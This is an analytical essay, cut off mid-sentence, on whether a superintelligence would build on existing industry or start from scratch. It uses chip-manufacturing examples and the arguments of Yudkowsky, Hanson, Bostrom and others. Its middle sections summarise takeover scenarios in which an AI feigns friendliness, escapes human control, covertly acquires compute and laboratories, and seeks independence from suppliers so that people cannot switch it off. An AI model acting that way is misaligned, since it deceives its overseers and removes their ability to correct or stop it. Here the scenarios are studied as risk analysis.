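# Would a superintelligence start from scratch or build on what already exists?

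## What "starting from scratch" could mean

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built one, but people have argued since at least the 1990s about what highly capable machines would do with existing human industry. Some expect a superintelligence to discard that industry and rebuild the world to its own design. Others expect it to use existing factories and trade at first and replace them later, while others expect it to need them for as long as anyone can foresee. They disagree partly about facts and partly because "starting from scratch" can mean several different things.

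Consider a superintelligence that wants more computers. It could take over the chip plants that exist, or it could build something of its own.

Taking over existing chip plants looks quicker than building new ones, but a superintelligence would still need outside supplies to run them. *After Israel and Ukraine, Taiwan business leaders fear Taipei-Beijing tensions ...* (Hunter, 2023), which describes the Taiwanese company TSMC's exposure to a Chinese attack, puts its share of the world's most advanced chip production at roughly 92%. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had told CNN that "nobody can control TSMC by force", because the plants depend on a constant flow of chemicals, materials, spare parts and engineering software from Europe, Japan and the United States, which an invasion would cut off. Liu had an interest in saying so, since he was responding to the suggestion that TSMC's factories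 give Beijing a reason to invade. Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, agrees with him in the same article, though he calls running the seized plants "extraordinarily difficult" rather than impossible. Both men are describing a case in which suppliers will not or cannot serve the plants' new owner. A superintelligence would not face the problem in that form if it paid the suppliers, or if nobody noticed that it controlled the plants.

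A rough parallel to the other option is Terafab, a chip factory that SpaceX and Tesla are building in Texas. *Everything's bigger in Texas* (Hong, 2026) gives its planned size as 100 million square feet, more than five times the floor space of the largest building now standing, with logic chips, memory and packaging all under one roof. The first phase has a budget of $16.8 billion, and the whole project could reach $119 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*. Even a project this close to starting from scratch, by two companies that have never made chips, depends on existing firms. The two companies are working with Intel to adopt its manufacturing process, and their buyers have been visiting toolmakers in Japan to ask for early delivery. The machines that print the finest patterns, using extreme ultraviolet light, come only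 from the Dutch firm ASML, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says Elon Musk is 'very serious' about TeraFab chipmaking megaproject*. ASML in turn has 5,100 suppliers (ASML, *2025 Annual Report*).

The building is new, the machines are new copies of existing models, and the recipe comes from another firm. Whether that counts as starting from scratch depends on which of these the question is about.

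The capital stock is economists' term for all the machines, buildings, grids and vehicles that exist at a given moment. TSMC's plants are part of it, and Terafab will be once it is built. People normally use existing parts of the capital stock to add to it. Bootstrapping is doing this repeatedly, using a limited set of tools to make better tools, then using those to make still better ones. *Total Nano Domination* (Yudkowsky, 2008), an essay on how self-copying factories would affect the balance of power, gives the everyday example of programmers using a compiler for one language to write an interpreter for another.

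Autarky means economic self-sufficiency, with little or no outside trade, whether by choice or misfortune. When ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argued that further export controls would only speed up China's work on its own chipmaking tools, he compared the country to a person in a desert without access to food: "how long does it take you to make your own garden?" Autarky is separate from bootstrapping, because a firm can bootstrap for decades while buying nearly all its inputs from others, and a subsistence farm that is close to autarky may never improve its tools.

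### Five things to reuse or discard

A superintelligence that needed computers could reuse or do without each of five kinds of resource: matter and energy, machines and buildings, designs, knowledge, and people together with their institutions (firms, contracts, markets, laws). These resources usually come together, but it is possible to have some without the others, and the chip industry has examples of most of the ways this can happen.

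Sources of matter and energy are the easiest to swap. A chip plant that leaves the electricity company and builds its own power station keeps its machines, its recipe and its staff. It will probably pay more for its power, which is one of Yudkowsky's examples of why firms do not bother. But no builder can do without matter and energy altogether. Even in the most radical proposals, the machines run on sunlight and are made from nearby atoms; Yudkowsky describes the environment, for a factory able to build from atoms, as "an unlimited supply of perfectly machined spare parts". At its most extreme, therefore, starting from scratch means starting from raw matter, without anyone's finished goods.

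Machines and buildings can all be new while everything else stays the same, as was Intel's policy for its factories. Craig Barrett, who ran the company's manufacturing and later chaired its board, recalls in Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009) that Intel once had half a dozen big plants nominally running the same technology, but each had its own equipment and recipes, and moving a product between them was nearly impossible. He ended the plant managers' independence and made every factory identical, down to the paint and the tiles. A new plant under this system had only new machines, but it copied its design and methods from existing plants. Intel did this for speed, and the *Intel Technology Journal* (1998) credits the method with bringing factories into production quickly, because each one opened with practices that Intel had already proved at high volume.

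A design can be new even when it is built with existing resources. Suppose a builder knocks down an old factory, melts the scrap, and uses the metal to build an entirely new kind of factory on the same site with the same grid connection. The matter, power supply and workforce carry over, but the design does not. Often nothing needs to be knocked down. A laboratory that synthesises DNA to order can make a wholly new molecule on the equipment it used for yesterday's customer.

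Knowledge lets someone make a design work, repair it, or think of a better one, whereas a design only specifies one particular thing. Intel copied its plants so closely that engineers matched the colour of the workers' gloves. Yet China Daily (2006) reported that employees from around the world still spent more than a year at a development laboratory in Oregon, each learning a small piece of the new recipe to take home. At least some of what they learned was probably tacit knowledge, know-how that people use but nobody has written down.

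Knowledge can also be transferred without the production lines, designs or staff that went with it. In the mid-1980s, when Japanese chipmakers were beating Intel badly, Barrett and his colleagues spent about two years touring Japanese factories. They concluded that their rivals were relying on statistical methods and the discipline to apply them, rather than on any great secret. Intel then used those methods on its own production lines, with its own designs and staff. Yudkowsky imagines the opposite case, in which a machine is transferred without the knowledge and industry that produced it. Somebody sends a modern computer back to 1950 with its software but none of the science written out. He guesses that the recipient, even if it were the Soviet Union, could not use the computer to take over the world, because there would be no chip factories to support it.

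Starting from scratch could also mean replacing people or institutions. Liu's warning is about an invader who has every machine in the building but has lost the firms that kept them running. If robots ran a whole plant with the same design and suppliers, they would replace its workers and little else. An institution can also outlast all its equipment. TSMC is considering a new campus in Texas, where it would spend about $8.6 billion on buildings and other property and $14.0 billion on tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*. The company and its way of working would be decades old even though every object on the site would be new.

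### The path and the destination

A superintelligence need not give up all five at the same time, or ever. Claims about the path (what it would use at the beginning and on the way) are therefore separate from claims about the destination (what would be left of the existing world at the end).

Someone who hopes to end up with different machines may still have good reason to begin with the usual ones. Elon Musk, for example, has praised free-electron lasers as a light source for printing chips, which would be a real departure from current practice. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab will reportedly receive its first EUV chipmaking tool* (2026) explains that Terafab's first plant will nevertheless use conventional ASML machines, because an untested light source would complicate the transfer of Intel's process and delay production.

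*Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), applies the same reasoning on a much larger scale. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that an AI would "piggyback on human infrastructure" until it developed something better. It would run on human-made computers and take control of human-built industrial machines. It would use existing robots to build factories for better robots, and existing DNA laboratories to develop its own biotechnology, until it needed nothing from outside. A self-sufficient AI could still leave human factories standing, though the book's title suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect this. In their account, the AI would start by using nearly everything that already exists, but it might eventually keep none of it.

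The reverse combination is also coherent, though people discuss it less. A superintelligence might build its own industry from rock and sunlight, in a desert or in space, without using existing machines, and leave the human economy and its machines running as before.

People often treat claims about where a superintelligence would start as claims about where it would end up, and vice versa. Liu's remark is about what the owner of today's chip plants needs today. Anyone who quotes it to show that a superintelligence would always depend on human suppliers is assuming, without argument, that those needs would never go away. Similarly, if a superintelligence could design a much better factory than TSMC's, that is a reason to expect different factories eventually, but it doesn't settle which machines would build the first of them.

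### Three positions

The first position is that a superintelligence would soon have its own, far better means of production, most often molecular manufacturing. This is a proposed way of building products, including more factories, by placing molecules precisely. Existing industry would matter to the superintelligence only briefly or not at all, and it would remake the world according to its own plan.

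The dependence view is that intelligence gets things done only by using existing resources, above all a world economy full of specialists. A superintelligence would begin inside that economy and keep depending on it.

On the intermediate view, a superintelligence would begin with existing plants, grids and suppliers and replace them as it built better ones, until little or none of the old capital stock was still in use.

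*Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, is a source for the first position and describes a factory that "swallows its own supply chain". The dependence view owes much to *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson 1999), in which Hanson grants that self-sufficiency is physically possible but doubts that it would be worth the cost. Chapters with these titles appear in the volume that collects the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky also co-wrote the supplement, which belongs with the intermediate view, but this is less of a change of mind than it may seem. His 2008 essay is mostly about what follows once somebody has a self-copying factory, and he stresses there that nobody would get one straight away. The supplement describes how an AI might get that far. The first and intermediate positions can agree entirely about the end result and differ only over how long it would take to reach and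 how much it would depend on human industry.

### Where they part

How useful existing industry would be to a superintelligence depends largely on how fast it could expand an industry of its own. The usual measure is doubling time, which is how long a self-expanding industry takes to double in size. By Hanson's figures, the world economy doubled about every fifteen years over the last century. Yudkowsky cites a much faster estimate by Robert Freitas, who studies self-replicating machines and calculated that some of them could spread through the Earth in two days. For comparison, SemiAnalysis expects the first phase of Terafab alone to take 20 months to build, 17 to equip and six to bring up to volume. If the new industry grew at a rate close to the world economy's, existing plants would be worth having for decades.

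Starting from scratch could also mean growing a whole industry from a seed, the smallest set of machines, materials and knowledge that would be enough. A production system's closure is the share of its own parts and inputs that it can make. Yudkowsky points out that closure comes in degrees. A machine might make 25%, 50% or even 99% of itself and still need an expensive computer chip from somebody else. ASML's 5,100 suppliers give some idea of how far chipmaking is from closure now, but they don't establish how small a seed could be, because ASML has never had a reason to look for the smallest one.

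The positions also differ on how far thought can replace experiment. If a superintelligence could work out by calculation what Intel's trainees spent a year in Oregon learning, it could do without human know-how early on. If it had to learn by running real machines and watching them fail, it would need machines to run, and the available ones would be human-made. Yudkowsky himself expected design and engineering to stay hard even after manufacturing became easy. He thought that Eric Drexler, the engineer whose *Nanosystems* describes molecular manufacturing in detail, had been cautious about everything except debugging. Drexler assumed that a broken component fails visibly, immediately and without side effects.

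Finally, whether to start from scratch depends on the cost of keeping what exists. Under the economic test, or scrapping rule, a working machine that is already paid for should be replaced only if replacing it costs less than keeping it, so a better design alone is not reason enough. Old technology often passes this test. TSMC, for example, is considering a Texas plant that would open in 2031 at least a generation behind the company's best. But if a superintelligence could make chips far more cheaply by other means, the land, metal and electricity that an old plant ties up could be worth more to it than anything the plant produced.

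## The case that it would redesign the world to its own plan

The expectation that a superintelligence would rebuild the world rests partly on an old comparison between things planned by one mind and things patched together by many. In *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes wrote that works by several people are often worse than works by one. He thought a building that one architect designs and finishes is usually more beautiful and better ordered than one that several people have adapted from old walls. He also observed that cities that grew out of villages have crooked streets, even where the houses are as fine as any, while an engineer with an empty plain can lay out a whole town properly. He thought the same was true of laws, and gave the example of Sparta, where some laws were very strange but all worked towards the same end because one person had invented them.

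The advantage of redesigning everything comes more from how the parts fit together than from the quality of each part. Somebody who replaces one house in an old city still has to fit it to the street and the neighbours' walls, so most of the city's faults remain. Industry has the same problem. Craig Barrett imposed one plan on all of Intel's plants, but he couldn't impose it on plants that Intel didn't own. A superintelligence that controlled the mines, the power stations and the factories could change everything together, so no new machine would have to fit an old one.

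Redesigning the world is only worth doing if a much better plan exists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the best-known account of how an AI might take over, thinks present technology is far from the limits set by physics. Much of it was also designed for needs that machines don't have. Factories have corridors, lighting, breathable air and controls at hand height because people work in them. Many stand where they do because a town or a railway was there first.

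Bostrom also argues that greater intelligence would bring the power to act on better designs. He says human brains have only slightly more abilities than those of other animals, but that advantage let people accumulate knowledge and dominate the planet. The computer scientist Ernest Davis disagrees, in a review quoted by *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book. He points out that brains had already grown by much more before humans appeared, without any such gain in power, so a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. That is a fair warning against inferring power directly from intelligence. Still, a system far better than the best human engineers would presumably find better designs than theirs, though how it would get them built is a harder question.

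Descartes himself did not think people should rebuild everything. He says nobody pulls down a whole city just to improve the streets, though people do rebuild their own houses, sometimes because the foundations are failing. He adds that public institutions are hard to rebuild after they collapse, and that long use has corrected many of their faults better than foresight could. He compares them to winding mountain roads, which traffic has worn so smooth that a traveller does better to follow them than to climb straight over the rocks. Some of this caution is about how little one reformer can do, which might not apply to a superintelligence. The point about long use is harder to dismiss, because a designer who started over could lose corrections that nobody had planned or written down.

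### A factory that supplies itself

Anyone who depends on others for materials does not fully control what they build. Yudkowsky's *Total Nano Domination* is about what happens when that dependence ends, although he mostly has rival groups of humans in mind.

Yudkowsky begins with computers, which people have used for decades to help make better computers. Yet no firm or country has ever turned an early lead into a lasting one and taken over the world. He thinks this is because a group's improvements compound only through what it makes for itself. His example is Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who wanted to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Such a team still buys its chips from Intel and its electricity from a power company. However good its software gets, it cannot make the chips faster or the electricity cheaper, because other people do that work.

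Suppose a firm learns to halve the cost of everything it does in-house. If in-house work makes up a tenth of its product's cost, the product becomes 5% cheaper to make, but if it makes up nine-tenths, the product becomes 45% cheaper. When the product is also the tool for the next round of improvement, the firm that does more of its own work starts that round with a much bigger advantage.

Yudkowsky borrows the symbol *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of further fissions each fission causes. A chain reaction grows only if *k* is above one. Similarly, a run of improvements sustains itself only if each one leads, on average, to at least one more of comparable size. He doubts that Engelbart's team would have sustained such a run even with its own chip plant and power station, because he thinks using computers to make computers brings too little gain.

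In Drexler's proposal for a self-copying factory, tiny machines would hold reactive molecules in exact positions and bond them into products. The machines would be made the same way, so one factory could build a second, and the two could build two more. Scientists disagree about whether this is feasible. If it is, such a factory might need no outside supplies of materials or energy. Its owners could then "localize off", as Yudkowsky puts it, and keep all the compounding gains from their improvements while the rest of the world carried on at its old pace.

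He then imagines a hundred groups racing to build such a factory, and one succeeding a week before the rest. If the factories copy themselves fast enough, that week is an enormous lead. But Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that this group would rule the world. It would still need weapons, surveillance or some other way to govern, and a week might not be nearly enough time to design them.

Yudkowsky also doubts that any group would achieve full self-copying overnight. Since self-copying comes in degrees, rival countries would probably reach the full ability in stages, with none of them very far behind. They would also keep their nuclear missiles. Living cells copy themselves, but he thinks they make copying look easier than it is, since evolution tends to build it into everything. He is willing to believe that molecular manufacturing could arrive gradually, without giving anyone a sudden military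 advantage, mainly because design and debugging would stay hard. Computers already do exactly what their instructions specify, and it still takes millions of programmers to get the instructions right.

Later in the essay, however, he imagines a world in which design has sped up as well. One group's researchers are software emulations of human minds, running on molecular computers at ten thousand times human speed. A fifty-minute lead over the group's rivals gives them almost an extra year of work. The group now runs its own "R&D chain", as Yudkowsky calls it, as well as its own supply chain. He says that he doesn't really believe in this world, and uses it to argue that races become less stable as the competitors do more for themselves. But a superintelligence, like the emulated researchers, could do the engineering whose difficulty was his main reason for expecting a gradual transition,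 although it might still have to build and test things.

Yudkowsky's answer to one reader suggests that such a group could keep buying from the outside world for some time. The reader asked whether he was assuming that the leading group could out-produce all the others. He replied that the amount of material was not the point, since a cubic metre of molecular computers and a megawatt of electricity might run enough emulated minds to outmatch a large group of humans. The group could buy a megawatt from the local power company, but it would have to keep the research in-house.

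### Secret preparation, then open construction

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* puts such abilities into a sequence, which *Superintelligence 8* summarises. Human researchers first build an AI that can help improve itself. It becomes better at this than the researchers, and its intelligence grows very quickly. It then makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and, if necessary, escapes from human control. It acts openly only after this, perhaps starting by killing humans so that they cannot oppose it.

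During the secret preparation, Bostrom's AI makes heavy use of the existing world. It might earn money online, buy or steal computing power, take control of laboratory robots, or persuade people to do physical work for it. In one example, which he takes from Yudkowsky, the AI emails orders to commercial DNA laboratories and gets somebody to mix the contents of the vials they send back. The result is a crude molecular machine that can build a better one, and so on up to molecular manufacturing.

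In Bostrom's most extreme version of open construction, the AI covers the Earth's surface with solar panels, nuclear reactors, computing centres and launch sites within days or weeks. Descartes thought nobody would attempt a redesign on this scale. The AI might not attack humans if it were sure they couldn't interfere, but the construction could still kill them by destroying their habitat.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a report on whether the US government could detect and respond to threats from AI, describes events in much the same order. In its scenario, a system wins the trust of a company's executives by producing research breakthroughs, then gathers resources and influence until it is confident of overpowering humanity. It might also study robotics, nanomachines and chipmaking so that it could rebuild the infrastructure it would need after a takeover. The report calls this particular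 scenario "quite unlikely", and Bostrom likewise warns readers not to fix on the details of his. Any story with this many steps is unlikely to happen exactly as told, even if the chance of something similar is not small.

Both stories depend on the AI pulling ahead of everyone else. Bostrom calls the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades or longer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats a rapid rise as one disputed position among several. Some people expect each improvement to spread and have visible effects before the next big one arrives, while others expect lasting bottlenecks however much of the research AI does. If the rise were slow, many firms and governments would probably have highly capable AI at about the same time, and the world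 might again be shaped by many parties with different plans.

Even a rapid rise could begin with existing infrastructure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI systems could do most of the work of improving themselves, with little human direction, and still depend on human infrastructure. In Bostrom's sequence, too, the AI becomes superintelligent on computers that people built.

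### Why an indifferent agent takes what it finds

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a reason why a superintelligence would want to rebuild the world even if it didn't hate people or have any particular taste in design. The paper describes an imaginary universe divided into regions and an agent with resources to share out among them. At each step, the agent takes an action in every region, limited by the resources it has put there. An action can change the region, use up resources or produce new ones. Resources include machines and techniques as well as matter and energy.

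The agent cares only about how things end up. If *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the final states of the *n* regions, its score is

*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

and it follows whichever possible plan gives the highest total. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term stays the same whatever happens there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it eventually returns all the resources it uses and also brings in new ones. Their example is making solar panels, which takes energy at first but later returns it. Suppose an agent is indifferent to what happens in one region, and a cheap lunch there would supply resources that let it score higher in the other regions than it ever could without them. Suppose also that the cheap lunch doesn't tie up anything the agent needs elsewhere. Then every best plan takes resources from that region, because leaving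 it alone would lower the agent's score elsewhere, and its score for that region is the same either way.

An agent that cares a little about the region may still take its resources. Suppose the agent can score 100 points elsewhere without those resources and 130 with them. If the region's condition can change the total by at most 20 points, the agent will take the resources, because the 30 points it gains elsewhere outweigh anything it could lose in the region. If the region's condition can change the total by 40, the theorem doesn't determine whether the agent will take them.

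A toy example in the same paper, the Bit Universe, shows how thorough this can be. Each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a digit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, but it cares about some regions more than others and about one region not at all. If the other regions start with enough 0s, it burns every digit in the region it doesn't care about, except perhaps one. If it did care about that region, it would turn the 0s there into 1s or burn them, again leaving at most one. In both cases, anyone living there who wanted to keep the original pattern would lose it.

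Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer people who expect a superintelligence to trade with humans or leave them alone. In the model, the agent trades only while it gains more from trading than it would from taking. The far greater supply of energy in space doesn't protect humans, because the agent can take both that and the Earth's energy, unless collecting the Earth's would use more resources than it provides. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it holds roughly 100 million joules of chemical energy. By those figures, burning the living matter would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, so an agent planning further ahead than that would mainly want the land.

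The agent in these proofs is idealised. It always finds the best possible plan, which no real system could do, and it stands outside the universe it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge both problems, and say that the model cannot show when a more limited system would start to behave like this. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, groups their result with several others and examines how much evidence they provide about whether AI will threaten human existence. The theorem leaves open whether anyone will build a superintelligence that single-mindedly pursues a fixed goal, one that gives no weight to the present arrangement of the world. If someone did, the theorem supports the claim that the system would have no reason to keep that arrangement once another served the goal better.

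### Would it refuse existing resources?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare predicting a superintelligence's behavior to playing chess against a much stronger program. You can be fairly sure the program will win, but you cannot predict its next move. Similarly, the argument that a superintelligence would redesign the world gives more support to predictions about the outcome than to predictions about the steps toward it. Even the prediction about the outcome assumes that the superintelligence has goals that a redesign would serve and enough power to carry them out.

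A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay asked, "Why would you not make use of resources from the outside world?" The commenter was more worried about companies like Google, which take a lot from everyone else and keep much of what they build to themselves. The comment seems right as a criticism of the idea that a group has to cut itself off to get ahead. A group can buy chips and electricity like any other customer and still keep its discoveries secret. But Yudkowsky claimed only that a group with a self-copying factory might not *need* outside supplies. It could still use them whenever they were cheap.

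The formal model supports the commenter's view. In it, extra resources are "never detrimental", because the agent can always leave them idle. A working chip plant is as much a resource as the metal in it. An agent willing to strip a region would also be willing to run the region's factories for as long as they were worth more running than as scrap. Only the final state counts in the model, so the agent gets no extra value from having built everything itself.

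The model leaves out some better reasons for refusing, such as secrecy. Suppliers keep records, and an order for unusual equipment could give the superintelligence away. That would be a reason to avoid particular purchases, but probably not to avoid the economy altogether. Until the superintelligence had something like Drexler's factory, an independent industrial base would require mines, smelters and power stations, which are much harder to hide than a rented server. In Bostrom's story, the AI buys and borrows existing resources while it is hiding.

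Speed is a stronger reason, at least once the AI has a fast-growing factory. If the factory doubled in size every day, it would be eight times as large by the time a three-day delivery from a human supplier arrived. Bostrom similarly thinks that taking power through politics or financial markets might be needlessly slow for an AI that could build with molecular tools. Until the AI has such a factory, though, waiting three days for a delivery is much quicker than working out how to make the goods from raw materials.

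The best reason for a superintelligence to redesign the world is that people might otherwise stop it. In Noema's interview *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips. He says it would soon realize that it would be better off without humans, because they might decide to switch it off. Anyone who supplies its electricity or spare parts has some of the same power over it. A superintelligence might therefore want to become self-sufficient much sooner than cost alone would justify, even if self-sufficiency is as expensive as Hanson argues. Even so, it would have good reason to use its suppliers to build their replacements. It could also reduce the danger while keeping its supplies by stockpiling parts, buying from several firms or quietly taking control of a supplier.

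A superintelligence that already had a self-copying factory could ignore the rest of industry with little loss. But it would have to get the factory first, and in Bostrom's illustration even the crude first version comes from mail-order laboratories. Descartes made a similar point when he set out to rebuild his own beliefs. He said that before pulling down a house, you need somewhere else to live while you work on the new one, and that people usually save the wreckage to build with. A superintelligence would likewise need to keep the data centres it was running on until it had somewhere else to run.

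## Whether intelligence needs existing resources by its nature

A superintelligence that kept its old data centres only until it had new ones would depend on human industry for a while. A stronger version of the dependence view holds that this would never end, because using what already exists is part of what intelligence is. If that were right, greater intelligence wouldn't make a superintelligence self-sufficient, and nobody would need to work out what self-sufficiency would require.

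Whether intelligence necessarily relies on existing resources depends on what "necessarily" means. The weak claim is that every thinking system uses matter, energy and information. The middle claim is that complex things can arise only through simpler things that already work. The strong claim is that an intelligence can never stop depending on the particular resources it started with.

Centuries from now, a superintelligence might run on sunlight and on computers it made from asteroid metal. It would use matter, energy and information, as the weak claim requires. It would have got there by way of simpler machines, the earliest of them human-made, as the middle claim requires. But it would no longer use any of the machines, suppliers or power stations it began with, so the strong claim would be false of it. If this scenario is possible, the weak and middle claims can both be true while the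 strong claim is false, so evidence for either of them is not enough to establish the strong claim.

### The energy cost of thinking

The weak claim has good physics behind it. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. Before a computer erases a memory cell, the cell could hold a 0 or a 1, and afterwards it holds a 0 whatever was there before. The cell now has fewer possible states, and by the second law of thermodynamics the surroundings have to make up for this by taking in heat. For one bit, the heat is at least

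*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *T* is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin (unrelated to the *k* of chain reactions). At 300 kelvins, the temperature of a warm room, the limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is very small. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that 10 million joules of sunlight fall on a square metre of land in a day, which at that minimum would be enough to erase about 3.5 × 10²⁷ bits. Existing chips use far more energy per operation than the minimum. A computation that erased nothing could in principle avoid this energy requirement, though it would still need physical memory.

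The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, known as Landauer's limit, depends only on temperature. It is the same whether the energy comes from a coal plant in Texas or from a solar collector that a superintelligence built for itself. The limit means that any machine that erases information needs energy, but it doesn't determine who must supply it.

### Resources in the definition of intelligence

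Dependence on resources isn't part of every definition of intelligence, though several definitions mention resources. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who compiled *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), define it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their collection also includes a definition of intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time.

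Yudkowsky defines intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. He measures optimization power by the fraction of outcomes a system might have produced that are at least as good, by the system's own preferences, as the one it achieved. The smaller the fraction, the greater the optimization power, and each halving adds one bit. A designer who picks one of the best thousand out of a million possible bridges has achieved about ten bits.

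Yudkowsky explains in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that he includes resources so that natural selection doesn't rate as being as intelligent as people. Natural selection has had 3.85 billion years, and he thinks human engineers with as much time and as many experiments would make far better products. Hanson objected that simply dividing by resources makes little sense, and suggested using economists' production functions, which describe how output changes with each input. Yudkowsky admitted that the division was "handwaving". If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion calculations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratio is the same, but the second mind may be much better designed. He thought he might have to settle for ranking some minds above others without giving each a number.

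Either way, the definition counts a system as more intelligent if it gets the same result from fewer resources, wherever those resources came from. Like the scrapping rule, this can favour either keeping a working power station or replacing it. Yudkowsky also wanted any good definition to give a very high score to something that could build its own nanotechnology and its own Dyson sphere, a vast array of collectors around a star. He is therefore unlikely to have chosen a definition that required intelligence to keep using human industry.

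A reader's comment under the same essay suggests that something is a resource if it could serve more than one goal and spending it on one makes it unavailable for the others. By this definition, whether a thing is a resource depends on what the agent wants, so there is no fixed list of resources that every intelligence must keep.

A different definition makes scarcity a condition of intelligence. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang (2019) proposes defining intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains that such a system is finite, open and working in real time. It has too little memory and time to store and process everything, meets tasks that nobody specified before building it, and has to respond while the world keeps changing. According to *On the universal definition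 of intelligence* (2026), by adaptation Wang means effort more than success. The system makes the fullest use of what it has, with no guarantee that this will be enough.

A system can be short of resources without depending on particular ones. A superintelligence with a thousand times today's computing power would still be finite and would still meet tasks that nobody had foreseen. It would satisfy Wang's definition whether it ran on a solar-powered computer on the Moon or in a rented data centre. The definition in *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) also requires an intelligent system to work with finite energy, time and memory, but doesn't specify where these come from.

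Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) treats the machine itself as given. They suggest characterising AI as the study of bounded optimality, which means finding the best program for a particular machine in a particular kind of environment. If *M* is the machine, *E* the environment and *L* the set of programs that *M* can run, the best program is

*l*ₒₚₜ = the *l* in *L* for which *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) is highest

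where *V* is how well the program can be expected to do. A chess program that tried to follow every line of play to the end would be perfect on an unlimited machine, but on a real one it would run out of time and lose. The bounded-optimal program is the one that gets the best results with the processor and the clock it actually has.

This definition fixes the machine *M* only so that programs can be compared fairly, though doing so makes it look the most like dependence on a starting resource. If the machine has a robot arm or a bank account, its best program may be one that builds a better machine and moves to it. Russell and Subramanian say only that their proposal to define the field this way "may, or may not, stand the test of time".

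No definition of intelligence could settle whether a machine could outgrow existing industry. If intelligence were defined as always relying on existing industry, a machine that outgrew that industry would not count as intelligent, but the definition would not have prevented it from doing so.

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), which builds on Wang's work, goes further than any of these definitions: "No system can be built (or build itself) completely from scratch". In context, this means that a system's designers have to give it some initial knowledge, perhaps very little, so that it can start to act in the world and learn more. That is a reason to think a superintelligence would need such a seed, which is close to the middle claim.

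### Two watchmakers

The best-known argument for the middle claim is a story in Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, each make watches of 1,000 parts, and their customers keep phoning. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora puts ten parts together into a unit that holds together, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. If the phone rings, he loses only the unit he is working on.

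Suppose each man has a 1% chance of being interrupted whenever he adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he gets through 1,000 steps in a row, and the chance of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 in a million. Hora has to complete 111 units (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but each takes only ten steps, and he gets through those without interruption about 90% of the time.

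Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora. An exact calculation gives about half that. If *p* is the chance of an interruption at each step, the average number of steps it takes to get *n* uninterrupted ones in a row is

[(1 − *p*)⁻ⁿ − 1] / *p*

Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora needs about 10.6 steps per unit, or 1,170 per watch, so the ratio is roughly 2,000. Simon's figure is higher because he allowed Hora only about five steps for each attempt, which is right only for interrupted attempts. Most of Hora's attempts succeed and take all ten steps.

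Hora's advantage shrinks quickly when interruptions are rarer:

| Chance of interruption at each step | Steps per watch, Tempus | Steps per watch, Hora |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 2,300,000 | about 1,170 |
| 0.1% | about 1,720 | about 1,120 |
| 0.01% | about 1,050 | about 1,110 |

In the last row Tempus is slightly faster, because he doesn't spend time joining units together.

Simon was mainly interested in evolution, where an interruption means that parts drift away before forming anything stable. He warned against taking the numbers seriously, but he thought it was clear that how long a complex thing takes to evolve depends critically on which stable intermediate forms are available. For an engineer, an interruption could be any mistake that ruins unfinished work. A superintelligence that made very few mistakes could therefore skip some stages that human engineers need. But this only works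 up to a certain size. Even with a 0.01% chance of failure at each step, the chance of assembling a million parts in one go is about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

### Experiments without stepping stones

In his story, Simon assumes that an unfinished watch falls apart. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested something similar in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), using digital organisms, which are short computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. Each population began with 3,600 identical programs that could copy themselves but do nothing else useful. A program that evolved to perform any of nine logic functions received extra processing time, so it could copy itself sooner. The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings of 32 binary digits and marks the positions where they agree. The programs had only one logical instruction, and performing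 EQU requires using it at least five times, along with other instructions in the right order.

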